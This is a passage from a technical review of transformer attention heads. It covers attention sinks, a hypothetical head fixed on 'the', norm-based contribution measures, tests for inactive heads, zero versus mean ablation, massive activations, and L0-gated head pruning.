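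The 17.3% for "function tokens" includes commas as well as articles. It does not show a preference for these tokens, because commas and function words make up a large part of any novel and Oskin does not report their share of the distant tokens.

Almost no head in Mistral-7B concentrates on one kind of target. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. In the median head, the top target received only 23% of the non-sink attention. When Oskin also counted distant function tokens as a target, 73 heads moved from diffuse to mixed, but none became nearly pure.

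This is the best evidence so far that fixation on function words is rare, at least in this model. A head that attended equally to every "the" in a long passage should have shown up as nearly pure, because most occurrences are more than 64 tokens away. A head that always attended to the nearest "the" would be harder to spot, since the census would usually count its attention as local. If a head put enough weight on one particular "the", the census would count that token as a sink.

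Most of the attention to distant function tokens comes from heads in the first layer. Tokens have not yet exchanged information there, and Mistral-7B encodes position by rotating only queries and keys, so every "the" has the same value vector in that layer. A first-layer head that attends to a distant "the" can therefore only add the fixed vector for "the", which may be long or close to zero and carries no information about the surrounding sentence.

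Oskin then tested whether this attention helps predict the next token, using the 16 heads that account for most of it. Oskin tried simple copying rules, such as repeating whatever had followed the current word in the stretch of text the heads attended to. These rules raised agreement with Mistral's predictions by 0.14 percentage points on one half of the novels and 0.06 on the other. The same kind of rule added about 1.6 points for 16 heads that attend to distant content words. Copying from a randomly chosen earlier occurrence of the current word added 0.30 and 0.49 points on the two halves, more than the rules based on the original 16 heads.

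Oskin concludes from this that distant function tokens pass no information to the attending token and only hold attention weight, as a sink does. I think this goes too far, because the test can only detect heads that help by copying. It would miss a head that added a useful constant or passed on grammatical information. Oskin also did not ablate these heads to see whether the model needs them.

There is better evidence for the sinks themselves. In two layers, Oskin spread the weight a head gives to sinks evenly over the latest 64 tokens, which harmed predictions more than replacing the head's output with zero. A head with nothing useful to add therefore does less damage when its weight stays on the sink than when that weight moves to ordinary words.

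### Do common words get more than their share?

A head fixed on "the" could be an extreme case of a mild preference that many heads share. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured the average attention each vocabulary item gives to every other. They tracked the 1,000 most frequent tokens in each of GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen-3 and two Llama models.

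The first position received 40–65% of all attention. In the four models measured with their full vocabulary, the 1,000 frequent tokens received 67–72% of the rest, only slightly more than their 64–68% share of the text. But these tokens include many content words, so the total might not show a preference for "the".

Adler and colleagues also report that "boundary tokens" in Llama receive 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content tokens. They define boundary tokens loosely as line breaks, punctuation and tokens at the edges of clauses, such as parentheses or a capitalised "The". An ordinary "the" in the middle of a sentence does not clearly belong to this group, so the result may not apply to function words in general. They also found that the tokens attending to boundary tokens were not the ones attending to the first position, so boundary tokens do not seem to be substitutes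 for the main sink.

A preference of this size is far from fixation in a softmax model. It corresponds to a score lead of only 0.34 to 0.53, compared with 6.1 in the earlier example. With sparsemax, a lead of this size could be more than enough for fixation. This comparison is rough, because the sparsemax calculation requires a lead over the highest-scoring other token and the Llama figure is an average. All the models in these surveys use softmax, while the head that Baan and colleagues found used sparsemax, so fixation on "the" may be more common in sparse models than in the models surveyed.

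Word frequency affects attention most at the beginning of training. Adler and colleagues studied training checkpoints from Pythia, a family of language models, and found that a word at first draws attention in proportion to how often it occurs. At that stage, after adjusting for frequency, the attention a head gives to different words varies by a factor of only about 1.5. By the end of training it varies by a factor of more than 20, although some heads barely change. A common word such as "the" therefore starts with a large share of attention in every head, before the heads specialise. Adler and colleagues do not report whether any head later fixes on it.

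### When an idle head and a working head look the same

A head that looks idle on a map of attention weights can still produce output that varies with the text. Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by how far their output departs from what token types alone would predict. Three of the top five attend to the start token, so they look idle on such a map. But for a given type of attending token, 90–99% of the variation in these heads' output concerned position in the text.

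Heads near the bottom of the ranking can be useful too. Four of them always attend to the previous token, and their average output is almost entirely predictable from the types of the tokens involved. Some of these four supply information to later heads that continue repeated phrases. The later heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to what came after it. A head fixed on "the" might be just as predictable, and one could not tell from its attention weights whether any later head used its output.

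## Measuring how much a head writes

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simple measure of how much a head adds to a token. It combines the attention weights with the lengths of the vectors that the head takes from other tokens.

### Weight times length

The head output stays the same if the output matrix multiplies each value vector before the sum rather than after it:

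$$o_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(W_O v_j)$$

Each token $j$ therefore supplies its own piece of the output. Kobayashi and colleagues take the length, or norm, of that piece as the token's contribution. Attention weights are never negative, so the contribution is the weight times the length of the transformed value vector $W_O v_j$:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

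Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its weight to "the", whose transformed value vector has length 0.2, and 0.05 to a noun whose vector has length 6. "The" contributes 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, while the noun contributes 0.05 × 6 = 0.30, which is more even though the noun gets only a nineteenth as much weight.

The length of the whole output also depends on the directions of the two pieces. It is 0.49 if they point the same way and 0.11 if they point in opposite directions. The output can't be longer than the sum of the pieces' lengths, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this limit to explain why a head that attends mainly to short value vectors leaves a token almost unchanged. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that long value vectors can cancel and leave a short output. In a head fixed on "the", they would cancel only if different occurrences of "the" had value vectors that point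 in opposing directions.

The vector lengths in this example are more extreme than those Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT on the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' survey. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average. In the head where they varied most relative to their average, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, a factor of 13. When "the" has 95% of the weight, the other words can contribute more than it does only if its vector is at least 19 times shorter than theirs. A head that concentrates on an ordinary word will therefore usually get most of its output from that word, unless training has made the word's vector exceptionally short.

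### Separators and frequent words in BERT

Training seems to have given BERT's separator token a short value vector. The gradient test by Clark and colleagues did not show whether the separator's vector is short or points in a harmless direction. Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators contribute little despite their large attention weights, because their transformed value vectors are short. Across all passages and heads, the weight on a separator and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector tends to be shorter where the weight is larger. This is good evidence that attending to the separator is a no-op.

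The correlation was weaker for the classification token (−0.34) and for periods and commas (−0.25). For all remaining tokens, including "the", it was −0.06. This group covers nearly the whole vocabulary of about 30,000 items, so a strong effect at "the" alone would hardly show in the group's correlation.

Kobayashi and colleagues then compared each word's frequency rank in BERT's training data, where 1 is the most common word, with the average length of its vector over all 144 heads. The correlation was 0.75, so rarer words tend to have longer vectors. Frequency rank was almost unrelated to attention weight, with a correlation of 0.06. When special tokens, periods and commas were excluded, the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of frequent words mainly by shortening their vectors, although it also seems to attend to them slightly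 less.

"The" has frequency rank 1, so its vector is probably short in the average head. But a rank correlation doesn't show how short, and the average is a poor guide to any one head. If the vector had length 1 in 143 heads and length 6 in the remaining one, the average would be 1.03.

Heads can differ in this way because each has its own value and output matrices. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute most of the variation in length to these matrices, since the representations that enter them vary in length by only about 12%. The average is an especially poor guide to a head fixed on "the", because such a head is unusual by definition.

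A small summariser may not treat frequent words as BERT does. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) measured how much of a token's updated representation comes from other tokens and how much from the token itself. In BERT-base, which has 144 heads, frequent words drew relatively more on other tokens than rare words did. The pattern was stronger in BERT-large, but absent or reversed in four smaller versions. The summariser with the "the" head has only four encoder layers, so it is closer in size to the smaller versions.

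The paper interprets the BERT-base result as a way of discounting uninformative words. The result also suggests that the position of "the" may collect information about the surrounding text, which a later head could read. This fits Ethayarajh's finding that the representation of "the" varies more with context than that of most words.

### Does a larger contribution matter more?

Kobayashi and colleagues tested their measure on a German-to-English translation model. For each English word entering the decoder, they picked the German word with the largest attention weight or the largest contribution, then compared these pairs with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0% for contributions and 29.8% for weights. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 60.4% and 68.5%. Weights did worse mainly because tokens such as the end-of-sentence marker received a lot of attention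 but had short vectors. The end marker that dominates attention in NLLB-200 may also contribute less than its weight suggests.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) reports a harder test, in which BERT had to fill in a word whose correct form depends on another word in the sentence. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the plural "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". Attention weights identified the decisive word less well than random scores did, while contributions did much better.

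The study then blanked out each word in turn and recorded how far BERT's confidence in the right answer fell. This fall had a rank correlation of −0.10 with attention weights and 0.19 with the lengths of contributions. The correlation was 0.26 for a third measure, Value Zeroing, which sets a token's value vectors to zero in every head of a layer and measures how much the layer's final output changes. It therefore includes the effect of the feed-forward network. All three correlations are weak, so the length of a contribution is a better guide to a word's importance than the attention weight, but not a reliable one.

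The model adds each head's output to a representation vector that is usually much longer. In BERT-base, representations have an average length of about 20. The transformed value vectors in one head have an average length of 4, so even when this head puts nearly all its attention weight on a typical token, it adds a vector only about a fifth as long as the representation.

Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) calculated this effect for whole layers. Tokens other than the one being updated accounted for 85% of the attention heads' output. Their share fell to 22% when the calculation included the updated token's existing representation, and to 19% after layer normalisation, which rescales the sum. A token can therefore dominate a head's output and still have little effect on the representation.

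### Finding heads that write little

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 scores for finding heads that do nothing, then tested whether the heads each score picked out could be switched off. They studied 14 language models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Six of the scores measure attention weights, value vectors or head outputs directly. The other six divide these by the average for all heads in the same layer. For example, if $n_h$ is the average length of head $h$'s output over all tokens, and the layer has $H$ heads, the relative output score is

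$$s_h = \frac{n_h}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} n_k}$$

A head with a score of 0.1 writes a tenth as much as the average head in its layer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the output before it is multiplied by $W_O$, while Kobayashi and colleagues measured it after. The choice made little difference to how many heads could be removed in the three models where Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried both.

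The researchers ran the test on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For each question, they scored the heads, selected some of them using a threshold, set the outputs of those heads to zero and recorded the model's answer. The selected heads could change from one question to the next. By varying the threshold, the researchers found how many heads they could switch off before accuracy differed from the full model's by more than 1%.

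On average, they could switch off 12.18% of the heads. With a score that measures only average attention to the first token, they could switch off 4.61%, so that score missed inactive heads that made up more than 7% of the total. The comparison somewhat favours the other scores, because it uses the best of the 11 other scores for each model. But the relative output score alone was the best of all 12 in eight models and among the top three in 13. In three models where they compare it directly with the first-token score, it identified an average of 8.6% of heads as inactive, against 2.6%.

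The first-token score did especially badly in the OLMo-2 models, where it found at most 2.1% of heads, while the best alternative found between 8% and 21%. These models often divide their attention between two sinks. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink. The output score can detect idle heads in both cases because it doesn't depend on where the sink is.

A high first-token score can still help identify dispensable heads. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed the one-eighth of Gemma-3-4B's heads with the highest scores, excluding heads in the first and last layers. Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%. Together, the two studies suggest that heads with high first-token scores are often dispensable, but that many dispensable heads have low scores.

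### An idle head fixed on "the"

A first-token score would miss an idle head fixed on "the". In the earlier example of a 400-token text, 20 occurrences of "the" share 96% of a head's weight equally. We assume here that the other tokens share the remaining 4%, and that the value vectors have length 0.2 at "the" and 6 elsewhere. The table shows the six basic scores for this head.

| What the score measures | Sign of an idle head | Value for this head | Would the score find it? |
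|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | High | 0.0001 | No |
| Entropy, or how widely attention spreads | Low | 3.3 | Probably not |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Low | 6 | No |
| Average length of all value vectors | Low | 5.7 | No |
| Length of the output at the last token | Low | At most 0.43 | Yes |
| Average length of the output at all tokens | Low | At most 0.43 | Yes |

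The first-token score is close to zero because the head puts almost no weight on the first token. Even if the text began with "the", the score would be only 0.048. Entropy would be 0.4 for a head with 96% of its weight on a single sink, and 6.0 for a head that attends equally to every token. The "the" head falls in between because its attention is spread over 20 positions. The average length of the value vectors also looks normal, since only 5% of tokens have short ones.

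Only the output scores combine the weights with the lengths of the vectors that the head takes. They would show that the head is idle, but not that it is fixed on "the". *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests finding sinks beyond the first token by looking for tokens with both high attention weights and short value vectors. For "the", this again means adding up the weights over all its occurrences.

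Sandoval-Segura and colleagues show examples of idle heads with a sink at the first token, at the second token and at two tokens, but none fixed on a function word. Their results still make an idle "the" head plausible.

### Short outputs that matter and long ones that don't

A head that passes the removal test may still write a fair amount. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, selecting 15% of heads on MMLU required a relative output threshold of 0.457, so some of the selected heads wrote almost half as much as the average head in their layer. Yet Sandoval-Segura and colleagues switched off 19.5% of this model's heads and kept accuracy within 1%. "Inactive" here means that the model can answer these questions without the head, even if the head's output is not close to zero.

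The measured effect of removing heads also depends on the test. When Sok and colleagues removed an eighth of the heads in Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.9% to 64.3%. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems that require written solutions, it fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. Sok and colleagues chose the heads by attention to the first token, so their result isn't a direct test of the output score. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used only multiple-choice tests, and some of the heads they classed as inactive may be needed for longer answers.

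There is also a mathematical reason why a short output can matter. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) approximates the effect of removing a head from the slope and curvature of the model's error. For a head with output $o$ at one token, an approximation of this kind is

$$\Delta L \approx -g \cdot o + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \eta_k o_k^2$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the increase in error, $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the output, and $\eta_k$ is the curvature along the output's $k$-th entry. The increase is proportional to the squared length of $o$ only in idealised cases, such as when the first term averages to zero and the curvature is the same for every entry.

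Suppose the first term is zero. Removing an output of length 0.3 in a direction where the curvature is 100 raises the error by 4.5. That is ten times the increase from removing an output of length 3 where the curvature is 0.1, which raises the error by only 0.45.

Long outputs can likewise have little effect. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked for heads whose output gets longer as a text becomes more like a story. If a model used these outputs to process stories, ablating the heads should harm its predictions more on texts that are more story-like. The correlation between the harm and how story-like the text was came to 0.27 for 28 such heads in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.65 for feed-forward neurons selected in a similar way. The comparison is uneven, since they ablated more than 4,000 neurons, but it shows that a head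 can write more on a certain kind of text without being especially important for predicting it.

The average length of a head's output also does not measure whether that output changes from token to token. A head fixed on "the" could write the same long vector at every token and get the same score as a head that writes a different vector each time.

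## Switching heads off in trained models

Removing a head can show whether the model needs the head's output to vary from token to token or needs only a constant, if researchers try both zero ablation and mean ablation.

### A head that always writes the same vector

Suppose a head fixed on "the" adds the vector $c = (3, 0)$ to every token's representation in every text. A unit in the next feed-forward network subtracts 3 from the first entry of each representation and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For three tokens whose first entries were 0.5, 1 and 2 before the head added $c$, the unit outputs 0.5, 1 and 2.

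Under zero ablation, the first entries stay at 0.5, 1 and 2. Subtracting 3 makes them all negative, so the unit outputs zero for every token, and later layers lose any information it provided. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average, which is $c$, so nothing changes.

The head looks essential in the first test and useless in the second because the model needs the constant $c$ but not the attention pattern. Deleting the head and adding $c$ to every token directly would give exactly the same predictions.

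*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) credits this argument to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. The paper applies mean ablation to the first-layer heads of a transformer that predicts number sequences, and the mean squared error rises only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. It concludes that the heads' outputs hardly depend on their inputs and that the heads are therefore less useful. The first conclusion is reasonable, although the error did double. The second doesn't follow, because mean ablation leaves each head's constant output in place.

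*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two parts:

$$o_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Here $\mu_h$ is the average output and $\delta_h(x)$ is the part that depends on the input $x$. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_h(x)$. For a head fixed on "the", the two tests together would suggest the following.

| Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Most likely explanation |
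|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | The model needs a constant from the head |
| Harmful | Harmful | The model needs something that varies with the text |
| Harmless | Harmless | The head is idle, or other parts of the model make up for its loss |
| Harmless | Harmful | The average misleads later layers, for example because the head usually writes nothing |

In the first layer, occurrences of "the" differ at most in their position codes, so mean ablation of a head that fixes on "the" should have very little effect on the model's performance. Mean ablation is a more informative test in later layers, where each "the" may hold information about the words around it.

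How researchers take the average also matters. A separate average for each position in the text preserves information about position, while a single average over all positions removes it. The two methods could give different results for the idle-looking GPT-2 heads that Adler and colleagues found, whose output varied mainly with position.

### Damage from the replacement itself

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant part of a transformer can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Replacing a head's output with its average is less likely to do this.

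In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model. The replacement deletes the information in the original output, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Only harm from the deletion shows that the model depended on what the component computed.

An average can insert false information too. If a head writes (4, 0) at half of the tokens and (−4, 0) at the other half, its average is (0, 0), a vector it never writes. Li and Janson therefore search for the constant that does the least harm:

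$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction when the component always outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower expected loss than $a^*$, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from individual constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest of those losses.

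Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. For the median component (attention head or feed-forward block), substituting the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So nearly nine tenths of the harm from zeroing a typical component came from the zero itself rather than from lost information. These figures come from one narrow task, but they are a good reason to distrust a result that rests on zero ablation alone.

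Li and Janson list work by Baan and colleagues among the studies that use zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero. A drop in ROUGE after ablating the summariser's "the" head would therefore show that the model depends on the head's output, but not that it matters which words the head attends to.

For some heads, the two methods give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for the math problems in GSM8K. Zeroing these heads lowered the model's score by 40.6%, and replacing their outputs with their averages lowered it by 36.3%. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. The model must need something from the five heads that changes with the problem, since their averages were almost no help.

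Mean ablation can also obscure differences between heads. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean-ablating a set of heads linked to reasoning lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean-ablating a comparison set.

### Removing heads one at a time

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) carried out the first wide test of removing heads from trained models. They zeroed heads one at a time in BERT and in an English-to-French translation model. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Only eight of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder changed the score significantly when removed, and in four of those cases the score rose. The full model scored 36.05, and the largest drop from removing one encoder head was 0.53.

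Michel and colleagues conclude that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". This qualification matters because removing one head at a time can't reveal a function that two heads share. If two heads both supplied a constant and later layers needed only one of them, each would look dispensable until the other was removed. When Michel and colleagues removed many heads together, they could take out about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply when they removed more.

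The decoder heads that attend to the source text were much harder to remove. In the last layer, keeping only the best of the 16 heads lowered BLEU by 13.56 points. In most other layers, a single head was enough.

To decide which heads to remove first, Michel and colleagues put a gate $\xi_h$ on each head, which multiplies its output, and calculated how strongly the model's error responds to the gate:

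$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| o_h(x) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial o_h(x)} \right|$$

The gate scales a head's whole output, including the constant part. A head that writes the same vector everywhere can therefore get a high importance score, just as it can look essential under zero ablation.

Even a simple ablation can be implemented incorrectly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads together, so it removed a mixture of all the heads instead of one. Huang compared the faulty and corrected versions on GPT-2, using a task in which the model is given four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects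 measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

GPT-2 got 99.5% of these examples right, so accuracy would often miss a loss of confidence that left the answer unchanged. Huang instead measured the log-probability of the right word. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered it by an average of 0.412 nats on new examples, compared with 0.029 for random heads. ROUGE can also miss a loss of confidence, because a summariser can become less certain of every word and still generate the same summary.

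The five heads were not clearly specific to copying. Removing them also harmed GPT-2's predictions on arithmetic, and in a larger test the difference between the two tasks could have been due to chance. Huang used only zero ablation and warns that the unusual zero output may cause some of the effect. Mean ablation could show whether these heads supply something GPT-2 needs for text in general, such as a constant.

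### Constants stored at the first token and at weak words

There is good evidence that language models store constants at particular tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few entries in the representations are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one example from Llama-2-7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 entries were this large. They always appeared in the same two positions of the vector, at the first token and at the first period or line break.

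The large entries occur at different tokens in different models. In Llama-2-13B, they occur only at the first token. In Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also occur at punctuation and at some words with little meaning. Sun and colleagues give "and", "from" and "of" as examples, but do not list "the".

They then changed the large entries in a single layer and let the model continue as normal. Setting the entries to zero in Llama-2-7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity, while setting them to their averages left it at 5.47. In Llama-2-13B, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729 with zeros and stayed at 4.88 with averages. Average accuracy on five sets of questions followed the same pattern. In the 7B model, it fell from 68.95% to 36.75% with zeros but only to 68.94% with averages. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries did no harm.

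This is the pattern from the worked example, where the model depends on a value that hardly changes with the text. But Sun and colleagues changed entries in the representations rather than ablating heads. Zeroing these entries changes both which tokens later heads attend to and what they take from them, so we can't tell from the collapse how much the model depends on any one head's output.

Sun and colleagues split the attention output at each token into the part from tokens with large entries and the part from all other tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the first part was nearly identical at every position and, in each of the three layers they examined, very similar across texts. The heads together therefore added almost the same vector everywhere, which Sun and colleagues compare to a bias, a constant built into a layer.

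The large entries can produce such a constant because the model rescales each representation before computing keys and values. Llama-2 divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. If a vector has 4,096 entries, of which one is 2,500, another is 1,500 and the rest are 0.2, the root mean square is about 46. Dividing by it shrinks the ordinary entries to about 0.004, while the two large ones become about 55 and 33. The rescaled vector then contains almost no information about which word it belongs to or what surrounded that word.

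A head that attended to such an "and" or "of" would take nearly the same vector from it in any sentence. If "the" had entries like these in some model, later heads would also receive almost the same input from every "the", and a head fixed on the word would supply a nearly constant vector. Without such entries, differences between occurrences of "the" would be more likely to reach later heads.

Sun and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2 in which every head had an extra key and value vector that did not belong to any token. The large entries disappeared, most attention went to the extra vectors, and the model predicted text as well as before. When they fixed the extra key and value at zero, which gave heads a place to put spare attention but added nothing to their output, the large entries remained. They also remained when each head received only an adjustable constant that did not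 depend on attention.

### Do other models need these constants?

Sun and colleagues changed the large entries in only two language models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a much wider range of models. It also began each text with the usual start token, which Sun and colleagues had left out of their main tests. The table shows some of its perplexity results on Wikipedia text.

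| Model | Unchanged | Large entries set to zero | Large entries set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Setting the large entries to their averages worked almost perfectly in every model in the table, which supports the claim that they are constants. Only some models need these entries, however. In GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, setting them to zero raised perplexity by at most 0.15. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse without them.

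Sun and colleagues list both Mistral-7B and Phi-2 as models with large entries at weak words. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing large entries destroyed Mistral's predictions but barely affected Phi-2's. They changed the entries at all tokens together, including the first, so neither result shows the effect of the weak words alone. The start token may also have taken over part of these words' role, since Sun and colleagues saw some of Mixtral's large entries move to the start token when they added one.

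Large entries are also less closely tied to words with little meaning than they first appeared to be. Owen and colleagues found them at words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models. Having little meaning may make a word a convenient place to store a constant, as Sun and colleagues suggest, but it isn't a requirement.

The extra key and value vectors did not work in every model either. In a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, they failed to remove the large entries, and the largest rose from 1,416 to 1,512. Attention concentrated on the extra vectors in the layers just after the large entries appeared, but it moved back to the start token from the seventh layer on.

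### A head that is idle on Wikipedia and active on code

A removal test can only detect what a head does on the texts in the test. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head active at a token when it adds significantly to the token's representation, and dormant when it adds very little. One head in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B was dormant on Wikipedia text, where it put its weight on the first token, but active on GitHub code, where it attended to other tokens.

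When Guo and colleagues zeroed the head's output, the model's predictions became significantly worse on code but hardly changed on Wikipedia. Someone who had tested only on Wikipedia would have seen a head that seemed idle, with a sink at the first token, and could have pruned it without seeing any harm.

A test that mixes different kinds of text can hide the head's use almost as well. Suppose removing a head raises the error by 0.2 nats on code and not at all on ordinary prose. If code makes up 5% of the test, the average error rises by only 0.01 nats, which is easy to mistake for noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues partly avoided this problem when they zeroed heads with short outputs, because they chose which heads to zero separately for each question.

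Guo and colleagues report that many heads in Llama-2-7B depend on the kind of text in this way. They presented this head because its conditions were easy to describe, so it is probably a clearer case than most. A head fixed on "the" could do the same if it attended to "the" only when the text contained nothing else it responds to. The summariser's head might then attend elsewhere in texts unlike the news articles Baan and colleagues used to examine it.

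### Pruning heads that attend to the first token

Sok and colleagues zeroed heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B before removing many first-token sink heads together. MMLU accuracy stayed close to its original level when they removed any one of the heads that attended most to the first token. Removing a head that attended little to the first token sometimes lowered accuracy, most often in Gemma, which has 272 heads, compared with more than a thousand in each of the other two models.

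They then compared their ranking by first-token attention with two other rules. One removes heads with small weights, and the other also considers the size of the inputs that the weights act on. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B with a quarter of its heads removed.

| Heads removed | Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 7.71 |
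| Most attention to the first token | 63.1% | 20.55 |
| Smallest weights and inputs | 57.2% | 10.75 |
| Smallest weights | 40.3% | 315.21 |

Attention to the first token was clearly the best guide to which heads to remove when judged by accuracy, but it was worse than the rule based on weights and inputs when judged by perplexity. The removed heads therefore did contribute something to predicting ordinary text.

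Part of that contribution may have been constant. Sok and colleagues suggest that heads fixed on the first token add nearly the same vector everywhere. They removed these heads by zeroing part of the output matrix, which also removes any constant. The pruning method FLAP adds the average output of the removed parts back to the model, but Sok and colleagues left this step out so that their results would depend only on the choice of heads. Their test therefore can't separate the loss of constants from the loss of information about the text. They also did not compare their ranking with random choices of heads, which would have shown how much accuracy a model keeps after losing a random quarter of its heads.

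Removing heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K, which requires written answers, much more in some models than in others. When Sok and colleagues removed an eighth of the heads, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 66.7% in Gemma-3-12B, from 49.1% to 44.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 39.2% to 26.3% in Gemma-3-4B. It fell even more in Qwen3-4B, as mentioned earlier. Sok and colleagues had measured attention to the first token on MMLU questions, so some of the heads they removed may have been idle on those questions but active when the model had to work through a math problem step by step.

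## Why pruning can keep a head with no evident use

Ablation removes a head and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the pruning that Baan and colleagues used, the rest of the model keeps training and can learn to do what the removed heads did. Even with this chance to compensate, pruning may keep a head the model doesn't need, because of the way the gates work.

### A gate on every head

The method comes from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, a 2019 study of translation models by Elena Voita and colleagues. It multiplies the output of each head $h$ by a gate $g_h$, a number between 0 and 1 that is specific to the head and does not depend on the text. Ideally, training would minimise the model's error plus a fixed penalty for every gate above zero. But the number of gates above zero changes in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and with 64 heads there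 are too many combinations to try them all.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, got around this by making the gates random. Each gate has one adjustable number, $\ln \alpha$, which determines how likely it is to be open. For every batch of training texts, the method draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each gate and computes

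$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln u - \ln(1-u) + \ln \alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad g = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s(1+2\epsilon) - \epsilon)\big)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a small $\beta$ pushes the result towards one end or the other. The second formula stretches the range slightly, so that it runs from $-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, and then cuts off whatever lies outside 0 and 1. Some draws therefore give exactly 0 and some exactly 1. Louizos and colleagues call this the Hard Concrete distribution. The probability that a gate is open has a simple formula with a smooth gradient:

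$$P(g_h \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\ln \alpha_h - \beta \ln \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}\right)$$

Training then minimises the model's ordinary error plus the sum of these probabilities, multiplied by a penalty coefficient $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{error}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes open gates more expensive. After training, the random draws stop and each gate gets a fixed value. Voita and colleagues set it to 0 or 1, whichever was more probable. Baan and colleagues used a formula from Louizos and colleagues, which also allows values in between:

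$$\hat{g}_h = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; \sigma(\ln \alpha_h)(1+2\epsilon) - \epsilon)\big)$$

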